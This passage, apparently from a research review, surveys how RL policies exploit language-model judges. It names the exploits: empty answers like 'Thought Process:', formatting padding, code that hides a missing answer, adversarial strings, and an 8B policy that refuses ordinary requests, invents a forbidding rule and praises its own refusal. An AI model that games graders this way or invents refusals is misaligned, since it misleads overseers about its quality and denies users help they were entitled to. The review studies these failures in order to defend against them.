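The table also allows a simpler test. If the gap protects a judge, the same judge should take longer to be fooled by the weaker policy. Of the four judges tested against both policies, three reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 sooner against the weaker policy, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached it at about the same time against both.

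One result does favour the gap explanation. At the threshold of 0.5, the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge about twice as fast, measured in steps, as the smaller policy did. This could mean that a more capable policy has an advantage only when the judge is good. But the advantage disappears at the lower threshold, and also when speed is measured by KL divergence. The final fooled fractions are equal once Wang corrects for right answers that the automatic marking misread as wrong.

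The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3 0.6B, did no worse than a judge of the policy's own size. But it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, nearly as many as the policy, so this pairing provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable.

### Accuracy predicted how far the fooling went

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between AUC and the final fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so the more accurate judges were generally fooled less by the end. The correlation between the gap and the final fooled fraction was weaker, at −0.30, and its 95% interval includes zero.

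The correlations with speed were 0.51 for AUC and 0.15 for the gap, and neither is clearly different from zero. The interval for the difference between them runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so they don't prove that AUC is the better predictor. The 12 pairings also share judges and policies, so they provide less independent evidence than 12 separate experiments would. Wang concludes that the data can't formally separate the two explanations. The direct comparisons are probably better evidence against the gap as an explanation than the correlations are for AUC, though they also rest on a few runs of small models on one task.

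Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less. Against the smaller policy, the final fooled fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.82 to 0.37 as the Qwen2.5 judge grew from 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion parameters. Across families, size predicted the fooled fraction poorly. It was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. The policies were also Qwen models, so sharing a family with the policy evidently didn't severely weaken the best judge.

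AUC puts those three judges in the right order, but it also leaves some differences unexplained. Llama 8B and Qwen2.5 3B had almost the same AUC against the smaller policy, but their final fooled fractions were 0.67 and 0.82. Wang looked for a better predictor among eight other measurements that can be made before training. The most promising one tracked the results of the first eight pairings very closely, but in a blind test on three new judges, its predictions of the final fooled fraction were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.10 for AUC. With only three judges, that test is also weak evidence.

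### A judge 15 times larger than the policy

The result most relevant to the strong-judge argument is that the smaller policy could still exploit the mistakes of the 7-billion-parameter judge, which had 15 times as many parameters. The judge accepted 16% of the policy's wrong answers at the start and 47% over steps 101 to 150, although the policy had written fewer than 10,000 answers by then. It still did much better than the judges from other families and the smaller Qwen judges, which ended up accepting between 76% and 99% of wrong answers.

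The policy was already writing answers that fooled the judge at the first training step, so the argument that a strong judge's exploits are too rare to sample doesn't apply here. Training increased the share of the policy's mistakes that fooled the judge, though how it did so is less clear.

The accepted answers are only a partial explanation. Wang had a language model classify 220 of them, 20 from each of 11 pairings, by first error. In 127, the numbers were right but the plan was wrong, for example because it lacked a step. Another 54 had an arithmetic error, and 28 misread a quantity. Most of the rest were right answers that the marking had misread or problems with a disputable reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave 0.73 to an answer in which the policy had read 4 feet 6 inches as 4.6 feet. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave 0.68 to a solution containing the line "3 * 2000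 - 500 = 550".

Nearly all of these answers were fluent, confident solutions of the usual kind, and they weren't padded. In most pairings, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't. Arithmetic slips were about as common among the answers the largest Qwen judge accepted (9 of 40) as among those the smallest accepted (10 of 40). As in the rubric experiments, the better judge seems to have made the same kinds of mistake less often, rather than making different and more obscure ones.

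Part of the rise from 16% to 47% may not be exploitation. Early in training, in the control runs as well, the policies' sampled answers became more like the answer they would give with the randomness turned off. This removes careless slips, so the remaining wrong answers are more coherent and harder for any judge to reject. Wang ruled out one version of this explanation by looking only at 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. The judge's fooled fraction on those problems also rose to 0.37, so the rise didn't come only from easier problems dropping out of the pool of wrong answers. The judge's false-positive rate in the control runs would be a more revealing comparison, because nothing in those runs rewarded the policy for fooling the judge. Wang recorded the judge's scores there but reports only the policies' accuracy.

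The extra false positives also did no visible harm during these short runs. After 150 steps, the smaller policy's held-out accuracy was still 33% with the 7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 32% with true answers. The accuracy of its training samples peaked at 47% in both cases. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge, held-out accuracy fell to 2%. The better judge prevented this collapse even though it did not stay hard to fool.

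### Judges that don't work out the answer

A judge that has to answer Yes or No immediately can't use its full ability. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how much this matters on the same set of problems.

In that experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy low. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. Its wrong answers also became more convincing to a larger judge. A model with 14 billion parameters that took no part in the training accepted 57% of the wrong answers from before training and 77% of those from after it.

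Instructing the judge to recompute the solution didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. But when Zhou required the judge to commit to an answer of its own before using the policy's, the rate fell to 1.2%. The reason is simple. If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

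false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on those problems.

This ceiling was about 7% in Zhou's experiment. When the same method supplied the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero.

This supports a more limited version of the strong-judge argument. Greater ability protects a judge if its verdict depends on its own solution, because the policy then can't get the judge to accept a wrong one through persuasion. This protection requires answers that can be compared exactly. The ceiling depends only on how often the judge is wrong, not on how far it is ahead of the policy. This also means Wang's results may reflect quick verdicts more than what a 7-billion-parameter model can recognise.

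### Why the weaker policy was often faster

AUC is an average, so it may barely reflect a rare kind of answer that the judge nearly always accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to check mathematics answers against a reference. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on a fixed test, but a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit it, which hadn't happened with the original judge. The policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3 with the original judge and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one. Wang therefore limits the AUC finding to ordinary chat models not specially trained as judges.

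Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain results like this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = (share of the policy's answers that use an exploit) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

Multiplying this by the number of answers per step gives the expected number of times per step that training rewards the exploit. To test the idea, they planted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone opening brace, in the early training of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. They varied how common each kind was and trained the policy against seven judges, all of which were given the reference answer.

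The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the main runs. The exploit with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most readily did so in only 6. Without planting, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps, because it almost never wrote such answers. No policy exploited the smallest judge, even though it had only 0.5 billion parameters, a third as many as the policy. That judge accepted each planted answer on at most 0.4% of problems.

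A policy's behaviour therefore matters, but not necessarily because of its capability. A weaker policy writes more wrong answers, so training has more chances to reward one. In Wang's first key pairing, about 76% of the smaller policy's early training answers were wrong, and the judge accepted about 27% of those, or roughly 20% of all its answers. In the second pairing, about 50% were wrong and the judge accepted 22% of those, or roughly 11% of all answers. The policy facing the wider capability gap was therefore rewarded for wrong answers almost twice as often early in training.

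The comparison is loose, because Wang's policies had no single exploit to spread. But Lyu and colleagues also found that difficulty itself matters. Their policies exploited judges only on problems that the starting policy rarely solved, where GRPO reinforces a false positive most strongly. If a capability gap is wide because the policy is weak, more of its training problems will be this hard for it, which may offset some of the protection the gap was supposed to provide.

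## A 72-billion-parameter judge that rewarded empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that accepted empty answers even though it had about ten times as many parameters as the policy. Unlike the judges in Wang's and Zhou's main experiments, it also had a reference answer, which should make judging much easier because the judge only has to compare two final answers.

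### A training run that collapsed

The researchers found the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The model in training wrote four answers to each question. The judge read the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, then replied YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0.

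During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. Its whole answer to 94% of them was "Thought Process:". Nearly all the other answers were similar openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of the answers as correct.

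This exploit was probably easy to sample, because many honest solutions begin with such words and the policy only has to stop there.

### Which judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten empty answers, each an opening phrase, a punctuation mark or a blank space. The judges were given the reference answer and told to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the average false-positive rate for the ten answers on a multi-subject question set and three mathematics sets of increasing difficulty: GSM8K, MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (problems from a difficult competition).

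| Judge | Multi-subject | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

On the multi-subject questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers more than five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B did. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted almost none on that set, but Claude accepted more than a quarter of the empty answers on MATH and AIME, and o1 accepted 18% on GSM8K.

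Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter judge accepted the fewest empty answers, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts on real answers agreed with people's only slightly more than chance. The share of empty answers accepted rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this weakness. On VerifyBench, which tests judges that have a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 89.1%. A developer choosing between them on accuracy would have picked the 72B model, even though it was far easier to fool.

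These models are now old: Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and the version of Claude 4 Sonnet from May 2025. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 all scored between about 95% and 100% on ordinary answers in the baseline set-up. They may well reject empty answers too, but their accuracy doesn't show that they do, since Qwen2.5-72B was about 94% accurate and still rewarded empty answers. Nobody appears to have published results of the empty-answer test for the frontier models of 2026.

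### Why a larger judge can do worse

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the question themselves. They had noticed that Claude 4 sometimes worked out its own answer and compared that, instead of the policy's answer, with the reference. If the judge's own answer is correct, it matches the reference and the judge outputs YES, whatever the policy wrote.

In Zhou's safeguard, the judge compared its own answer with the policy's, so the policy could get a wrong answer accepted only on problems the judge got wrong. If a judge instead compares its own answer with the reference, its false-positive rate on empty answers equals the share of problems it gets right, so the rate rises as the judge gets better at mathematics.

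One way to test the explanation is to remove the question from the judge's prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K, from 79% to 3% on MATH, from 54% to zero on AIME and from 51% to 5% on the multi-subject set. On a fifth set, of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, so something else must have been causing false positives there. Zhao and colleagues call the test a partial validation of their hypothesis.

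*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also supports this. Researchers replaced the reference answers with different ones and found that judges tended to rely on their own knowledge when the new reference contradicted it. When the new reference agreed with their knowledge, judges graded almost as accurately as they had with the original.

Zhao and colleagues' data allow another check, which they don't discuss. They also had four judges reason step by step before deciding, and took the majority of five verdicts. Reasoning should help a judge solve a problem, so if the explanation is right, the judge should now accept empty answers mostly on problems within its ability. The false-positive rates with reasoning were:

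| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 96.7% | 82.8% | 57.4% |

All four judges accept a smaller share of empty answers as the problems get harder, and on each problem set the larger model in each family accepts more than the smaller one. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 13% of empty answers without reasoning and 88% with it. On AIME, where reasoning presumably didn't help it solve much, the rate hardly changed.

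The explanation doesn't fully account for Llama 3 8B. Without reasoning, it accepted about 80% of empty answers at every level of difficulty, including on competition problems that it had little chance of solving without written steps. That looks more like a general tendency to output YES.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that the prompt matters more than size. They tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of them on average. Judges without special training normally saw only the reference and the policy's answer, not the question, and their prompt told them to reject nonsense. Under those conditions, larger judges were generally harder to fool, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a version of the same model specialised in mathematics, accepted 12%.

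The same 72-billion-parameter model accepted almost no empty answers with one prompt and most of them with another, so a judge's size doesn't determine how easy it is to fool with an empty answer. For the strong-judge argument, this means capability protects a judge only if the judge uses it to evaluate the policy's answer.

### Training the judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by fine-tuning. They started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a specialised judge. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it NO. These sentences typically restated the task. They made sure none matched the ten test answers.

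Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter judge on all 180,000 examples reduced the share of empty answers it accepted from 12.6% to 0.1%, averaged over the five sets of questions. It also didn't make the judge too strict, since the judge's agreement with human graders rose from 0.80 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The 20,000 extra examples account for less of the improvement than this suggests, because the judge fine-tuned on only the original 160,000 already accepted just 1.1%. The extra examples mainly helped with the worst remaining cases, lowering the highest acceptance rate for any one empty answer on any set from 11.5% to 2.9%.

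Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same judge that had rewarded empty answers, labeled the original 160,000 examples. The small judge learned from these labels without picking up the large judge's weakness, presumably because the examples contained few empty answers for the large judge to get wrong.

### Searching for more exploits automatically

A judge that rejects ten known exploits may still accept others. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) presents an automated search for short strings that turn a judge's No into a Yes. The search uses the judge's own predictions of what text is likely to come next, so it produces strings that a language model might plausibly write. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring sequence for Starling that no policy would ever sample.

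They searched for strings that would fool six general-purpose judges with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, at least one of the strings found fooled the judge for each of more than 90% of the questions. A search could yield hundreds of strings, and the median string fooled a judge on 30% of the questions.

The strings also worked best when they replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues instead appended them to a wrong solution, the six general-purpose judges accepted at most 28%. This fits the idea that an empty answer is dangerous because it contains nothing the judge can mark wrong.

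The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge from Zhao and colleagues mostly resisted the new strings. At least one string fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the set, and none worked when added to a wrong solution. But the judge without the 20,000 extra examples was fooled almost as rarely, on 2% to 11% of questions. The extra examples evidently helped more against empty answers that resembled them than against new kinds. Li and colleagues found the strings by searching on other judges, so a search directly on the repaired judge might be more successful.

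They also fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter judge, on strings from their own search. Fine-tuning reduced the share of questions on which at least one string from a separate test set fooled the judge from 98% to 0.4%. When they reran the search on the fine-tuned judge, none of the 807 candidate strings worked. Filtering out suspicious symbols and formatting had been far less effective, because ordinary words also fooled this judge.

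### Does the repair hold during training?

Li and colleagues then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-30B as the judge, without showing the policy any of the strings. Each run covered 500 steps and 8,000 answers to MATH problems. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, and so did 3 of 10 on GSM8K. None of the 20 runs with the repaired judge collapsed. Across the runs with the original judge, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty, so the policy had found by itself nearly the same exploit that Zhao and colleagues discovered by accident, even though the judge had about 60 times as many parameters as the policy.

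Li and colleagues also used a larger, 7-billion-parameter policy with the original judge. The judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers in each of three runs, so none of the runs counted as collapsed. The larger policy solved more problems than the smaller one and exploited the judge less, so, as in Wang's experiment, a wider capability gap between policy and judge gave no extra protection.

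A judge that resists fixed test strings can still be exploited during training. General-Verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to check answers, was the most robust judge in the string tests, where even the full collection fooled it on fewer than 4% of questions. But when it supplied the training reward, all five runs collapsed. The policy learned to write solutions that broke off before reaching an answer, which the string search had not covered. General-Verifier made up the missing answer and then approved it.

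### Other accidental discoveries

Huang and colleagues saw something similar with their fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge. For about 450 training steps, its rewards stayed close to those from GPT-4o, which served as the gold reward. Then the judge's rewards jumped, and the gold reward later fell steeply. The policy had started writing either a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish.

In a separate test, the original version of that judge also accepted 24% of empty answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit it. Another possible explanation is that the policy rarely wrote such answers, as in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A different 3-billion-parameter judge, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of most kinds of worthless answer. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of the gold reward during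 training.

Answers don't have to be empty to exploit a judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, that learned to get high scores from GPT-4o through formatting. The policy trained on factual questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with reference answers. On a separate set of questions that GPT-4o also graded, the policy scored roughly 5% for about 400 steps, then reached about 95% within a few hundred more.

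The policy hadn't learned any new facts. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31% of its answers correct, but only 7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why 31% is so much lower than 95%, so the full size of the effect is uncertain. Five repeat gradings gave almost the same result, so inconsistent judging alone doesn't explain the effect. The policy had started adding headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of invented "key context" to its answers.

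To test whether formatting was responsible, Su told GPT-4o to add this kind of structure to other policies' answers without changing their content. Those policies' scores rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, though part of the increase could have come from GPT-4o correcting some answers anyway. But when GPT-4o reformatted the exploiting policy's answers to its training questions, that policy's score fell, which suggests that it had already found a style the judge favoured.

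The exploit appeared in only one of Su's 16 runs. Three larger policies trained on the same questions with the same judge behaved normally. Su later replaced the judge's long, example-filled instructions with a five-line prompt and hasn't seen the problem again in many further runs. The shorter prompt may have fixed it, but because the exploit had appeared only once, its absence since then could also be luck.

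A policy can also hide the lack of an answer behind complex code. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, trained agents to carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as finding the contact who shares the most calendar events with the user. A program checked exact details, and a language model judged free text such as the agent's final message. On search tasks, where only that message was checked, the agent learned to fill it with increasingly complex code. In the paper's example, the judge accepted code that describes how one might count the events but never names a contact.

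The researchers stopped the exploit by having the judge also check the style of each message, whatever the task. In a later test on 450 runs that people had labelled, the full checker, with Llama 3.3 70B as its judge, agreed with the labels 98% of the time. The same model agreed only 72% of the time when it was given all the criteria at once, without the program's exact checks, mostly because it accepted too many failed runs.

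## An 8-billion-parameter model that fooled far larger judges

GPT-OSS-120B was hard to exploit when it graded medical and science answers one criterion at a time. But in March 2026, a research team reported that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to get high marks from it by refusing ordinary requests. The policy found this exploit while training against a judge with 4 billion parameters, and had never trained against GPT-OSS-120B.

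### A gold judge and its smaller imitators

The team wanted to compare judges that reason before giving a mark with judges that give one immediately. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and treated its marks, from 0 to 9, as correct. They then used those marks to fine-tune smaller judges from the Qwen3 family.

The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned to output the gold judge's mark directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion. They first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for agreeing with its marks.

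Three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, then trained against the judges with GRPO. The reward was the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each score. If a judge puts 20% on a 4, 50% on a 5 and 30% on a 6, the reward is 5.1. A policy gets a slightly higher reward if it makes the 6 slightly more likely, which can help it build an exploit in stages.

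The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate instructions so that the researchers could track the gold reward, but it had no direct influence on this training. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so the longest produced about 1.2 million answers if the batch size counts answers, or 9.8 million if it counts instructions with eight answers each.

### Judges that gave a mark immediately

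Every policy trained with a judge of this kind eventually exploited it. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and let the policy reach a higher peak score from the gold judge, as Gao and colleagues had found in 2022. But even the 14-billion-parameter judge, nearly twice the size of the largest policy, didn't prevent the collapse.

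The team tried two remedies with the small judge. The first was a KL penalty, but the Llama policy exploited the judge at all four strengths tested, between 0.001 and 0.1. The second was a rubric for each instruction, written by the gold judge. The rubrics made the small judge's scores more accurate, but the policies still learned to exploit it.

### Gold scores that kept rising

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, training appeared to succeed. The policies again earned nearly the maximum reward, but this time their scores from the gold judge rose too, fairly slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, the policies' gold scores declined during training, though less severely than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

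The small judges' accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Collapsed |
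| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning agreed with the gold judge less often than either version of the 14-billion-parameter judge did. Yet the policies trained against the smaller judge were the ones whose gold scores kept rising.

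### What the Llama policy had learned

The researchers then read 100 answers from the Llama policy that had trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused requests that any chat model should be able to meet, such as one for a short essay about personal habits. It invented a rule that forbade the request and added praise for its own refusal, presented as if the answer had already ended.

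In one published case, GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real. It concluded in its written reasoning that the refusal was correct and that the answer contained nothing manipulative. It gave the answer a 9, although the user would have received nothing useful.

The instructions for the gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, already told it to look for answers designed to win high marks and to treat them as very poor. The team had added this warning after seeing manipulative answers in a preliminary study. After finding the new strategy, they added rules aimed at it and tried several versions of the prompt, but the judge still missed it. OpenAI had also trained the judge to resist text that poses as instructions before the team added its own protections.

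The exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the experiment. The test was Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, here Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers about 90% of the time on creative writing. The table includes a second Llama policy, which was trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs.

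| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained with a judge that compares | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained with a judge that gives marks | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 15.5% | 9.2% |

By these figures, an 8-billion-parameter model was about as good at creative writing as o3 and far better than a model nine times its size.

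The second Llama policy used a different trick. In the published example, it did attempt the task, which was to write a short program. It then added requirements that the user had never stated and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 treated these as the user's requirements and marked down the rival answer for not meeting them.

For hard prompts, the benchmark has the judge write its own answer before comparing the other two. Zhou found a similar safeguard very effective on arithmetic problems, but this one didn't help because GPT-4.1's own answer also followed the invented requirements. Solving the problem first protects a judge only if the policy can't change how the judge interprets the problem. When Zhou used the safeguard to supply the training reward, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, which would block this trick.

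The two Qwen policies did not reach the same benchmark scores, and the researchers suspect the starting model was the reason. Model families seem to vary in how readily they pick up such behaviour. In coding experiments, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly unless someone asked them to look for exploits, while GPT-OSS models carried the behaviour over to new problems much more readily. Some of the Qwen policies' rise in gold score may therefore reflect better answers, and the detailed evidence of exploitation comes from Llama.

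### How the exploit carried upward

The Llama policy only ever received rewards from the small judge, so the exploit must have worked on that judge first. It could have stopped working on the larger one. Splitting the small judge's error into two parts makes it easier to see why it didn't:

small judge's mark − true quality = (small judge's mark − gold judge's mark) + (gold judge's mark − true quality)

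Suppose a useless refusal deserves a 1. If the small judge gives it a 9 and the gold judge gives it a 2, nearly all of the small judge's error is disagreement with the gold judge, and the researchers see the gold score fall. If both judges give it a 9, they share the full error of 8 points, and the refusal looks like an excellent answer. Making the small judge a better copy of the gold judge reduces only the disagreement, so it removes the exploits that the researchers could have noticed and leaves the ones that fool both judges.

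The experiments with other small judges support this explanation. Without distillation, the reasoning judges still learned to match the gold judge's marks, but they developed their own reasoning to do it. Policies exploited these judges too, but the gold judge wasn't fooled. The team also distilled 8-billion-parameter judges from shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning. Policies got the lowest gold scores when their judge had learned from the shortest version, which averaged 43 tokens. Their scores were higher with a medium version of about 200 tokens, and highest with the full reasoning of about 980 tokens. So an exploit seems to work on the large judge too when the small judge has learned how the large one reasons, and matching its final marks doesn't seem to be enough.

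A similar effect may explain why Raychev and colleagues found the opposite result for reasoning. In their story-writing experiments, judges that answered immediately trained better policies, according to a gold judge that also answered immediately. Here, the gold judge reasoned, and the judges that had copied its reasoning trained better policies. In both cases, the judges that worked most like the gold judge did best, so the results might reflect how the policies were measured as much as how good they were.

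Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 didn't supply any of the training data and the policy fooled it anyway. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so they may have weaknesses in common. But Zhou found exploits that carried across developers as well, and measured them against known answers to arithmetic problems, so no gold judge could be fooled. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had trained on its own verdicts, other judges that had no part in the training accepted more of its wrong answers:

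| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

Zhou then rewarded the policy only when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted its answer. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, and the share that passed a separate 14-billion-parameter judge rose from 56% to 85%. The policy's true accuracy didn't change. Training against several judges at once seems to have favoured mistakes that judges in general accept.

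These results weaken the argument that a strong judge's exploits are too rare for a small policy to find. That argument assumes the policy has to search by having the strong judge score its answers. A policy can instead train against a weaker judge, where partial credit may be easier to get, and learn an exploit that also works on the stronger one. However, the experiment didn't include training directly against GPT-OSS-120B, so it doesn't show whether the Llama policy would have found the exploit that way. The strong judge might have given low scores to half-finished versions of the exploit.

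A laboratory could easily repeat this set-up by accident. Running a large judge millions of times is expensive, so an obvious way to save money is to distil it into a small judge for training and keep the original to check the results.

### Why the exploit appeared late

If the team had stopped at step 600, they would have seen gold scores rising slowly and no sign of the later jump. Stopping there would have been reasonable, because a full run took about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs for the policy and by default another 32 for the reasoning judge. Most of the experiments with language-model judges described so far were shorter than 600 steps.

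The planted exploits studied by Lyu and colleagues help to explain such delays. In their main runs, an exploit took hold after the judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 answers that used it. The wait was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, the number of rewarded uses per step that they expected at the start:

steps until the exploit takes hold ≈ constant / exposure

By this rule, if an exploit with an exposure of 2 takes hold at step 250, one with an exposure of 0.5 takes hold at about step 1,000. A 600-step run would reveal only the first.

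The same rule suggests that some exploits are out of reach of any realistic run. Before planting, only 19 of 174,760 answers from the starting policy belonged to any of the 14 kinds that Lyu and colleagues studied. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, their exposure would have been below 0.03, which implies a wait of more than 16,000 steps. This estimate extrapolates far beyond runs of 300 steps and assumes that nothing else in training makes the exploit more common.

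In a longer run, a policy can also replace one exploit with a better one. In one set-up, Lyu and colleagues planted two exploits. The judge accepted the more common one 69% of the time and the rarer one 86% of the time. The more common exploit spread first. Once most answers in each group used it, the group's average score approached 0.69, so GRPO could reinforce only answers that the judge accepted more often than that. The second exploit then took over in both runs.

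The Llama policy's exploit may have developed in a similar way. Chat models can already refuse requests, and refusing, inventing a rule and praising the refusal could each have slightly raised the score the small judge gave. That would fit a long period of slow improvement followed by a fast one, but the team didn't trace how the strategy formed.

The formatting exploit in *When the Judge Gets Played* also appeared late, and in only one of 16 runs, so developers looking for exploits that emerge slowly may need to train for longer and repeat those long runs.

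### When the gold judge is fooled too

A falling gold score is good evidence that a policy is exploiting its training judge, but a rising one is weaker evidence that the policy is getting better, because it may have learned to exploit both judges. Readers who saw only the scores would naturally have concluded that a 4-billion-parameter judge can safely train a model twice its size to write nearly as well as o3, but the researchers read the answers and found that this was wrong.

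This matters for other research, which often treats a strong model's grades as the truth. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, trained policies on medical and science questions with smaller judges and used GPT-OSS-120B as the external grader. Nothing suggests that those policies fooled the grader, and a policy that refused to answer would presumably fail most of the criteria in its detailed rubrics. But a rising score from GPT-OSS-120B can't by itself rule out a subtler exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate has the same limitation, since it would miss anything that fooled their panel of frontier models.

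New test questions don't reveal that a model is exploiting its grader if the same grader marks the answers. The policy in *When the Judge Gets Played* got high marks on new questions because GPT-4o graded those too. Comparing its answers with the reference answers exposed the exploit.

A second judge from a different developer helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They used judges of similar size from four laboratories, all set to be strict. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Strict judges reject many answers, so some of this overlap would happen by chance.

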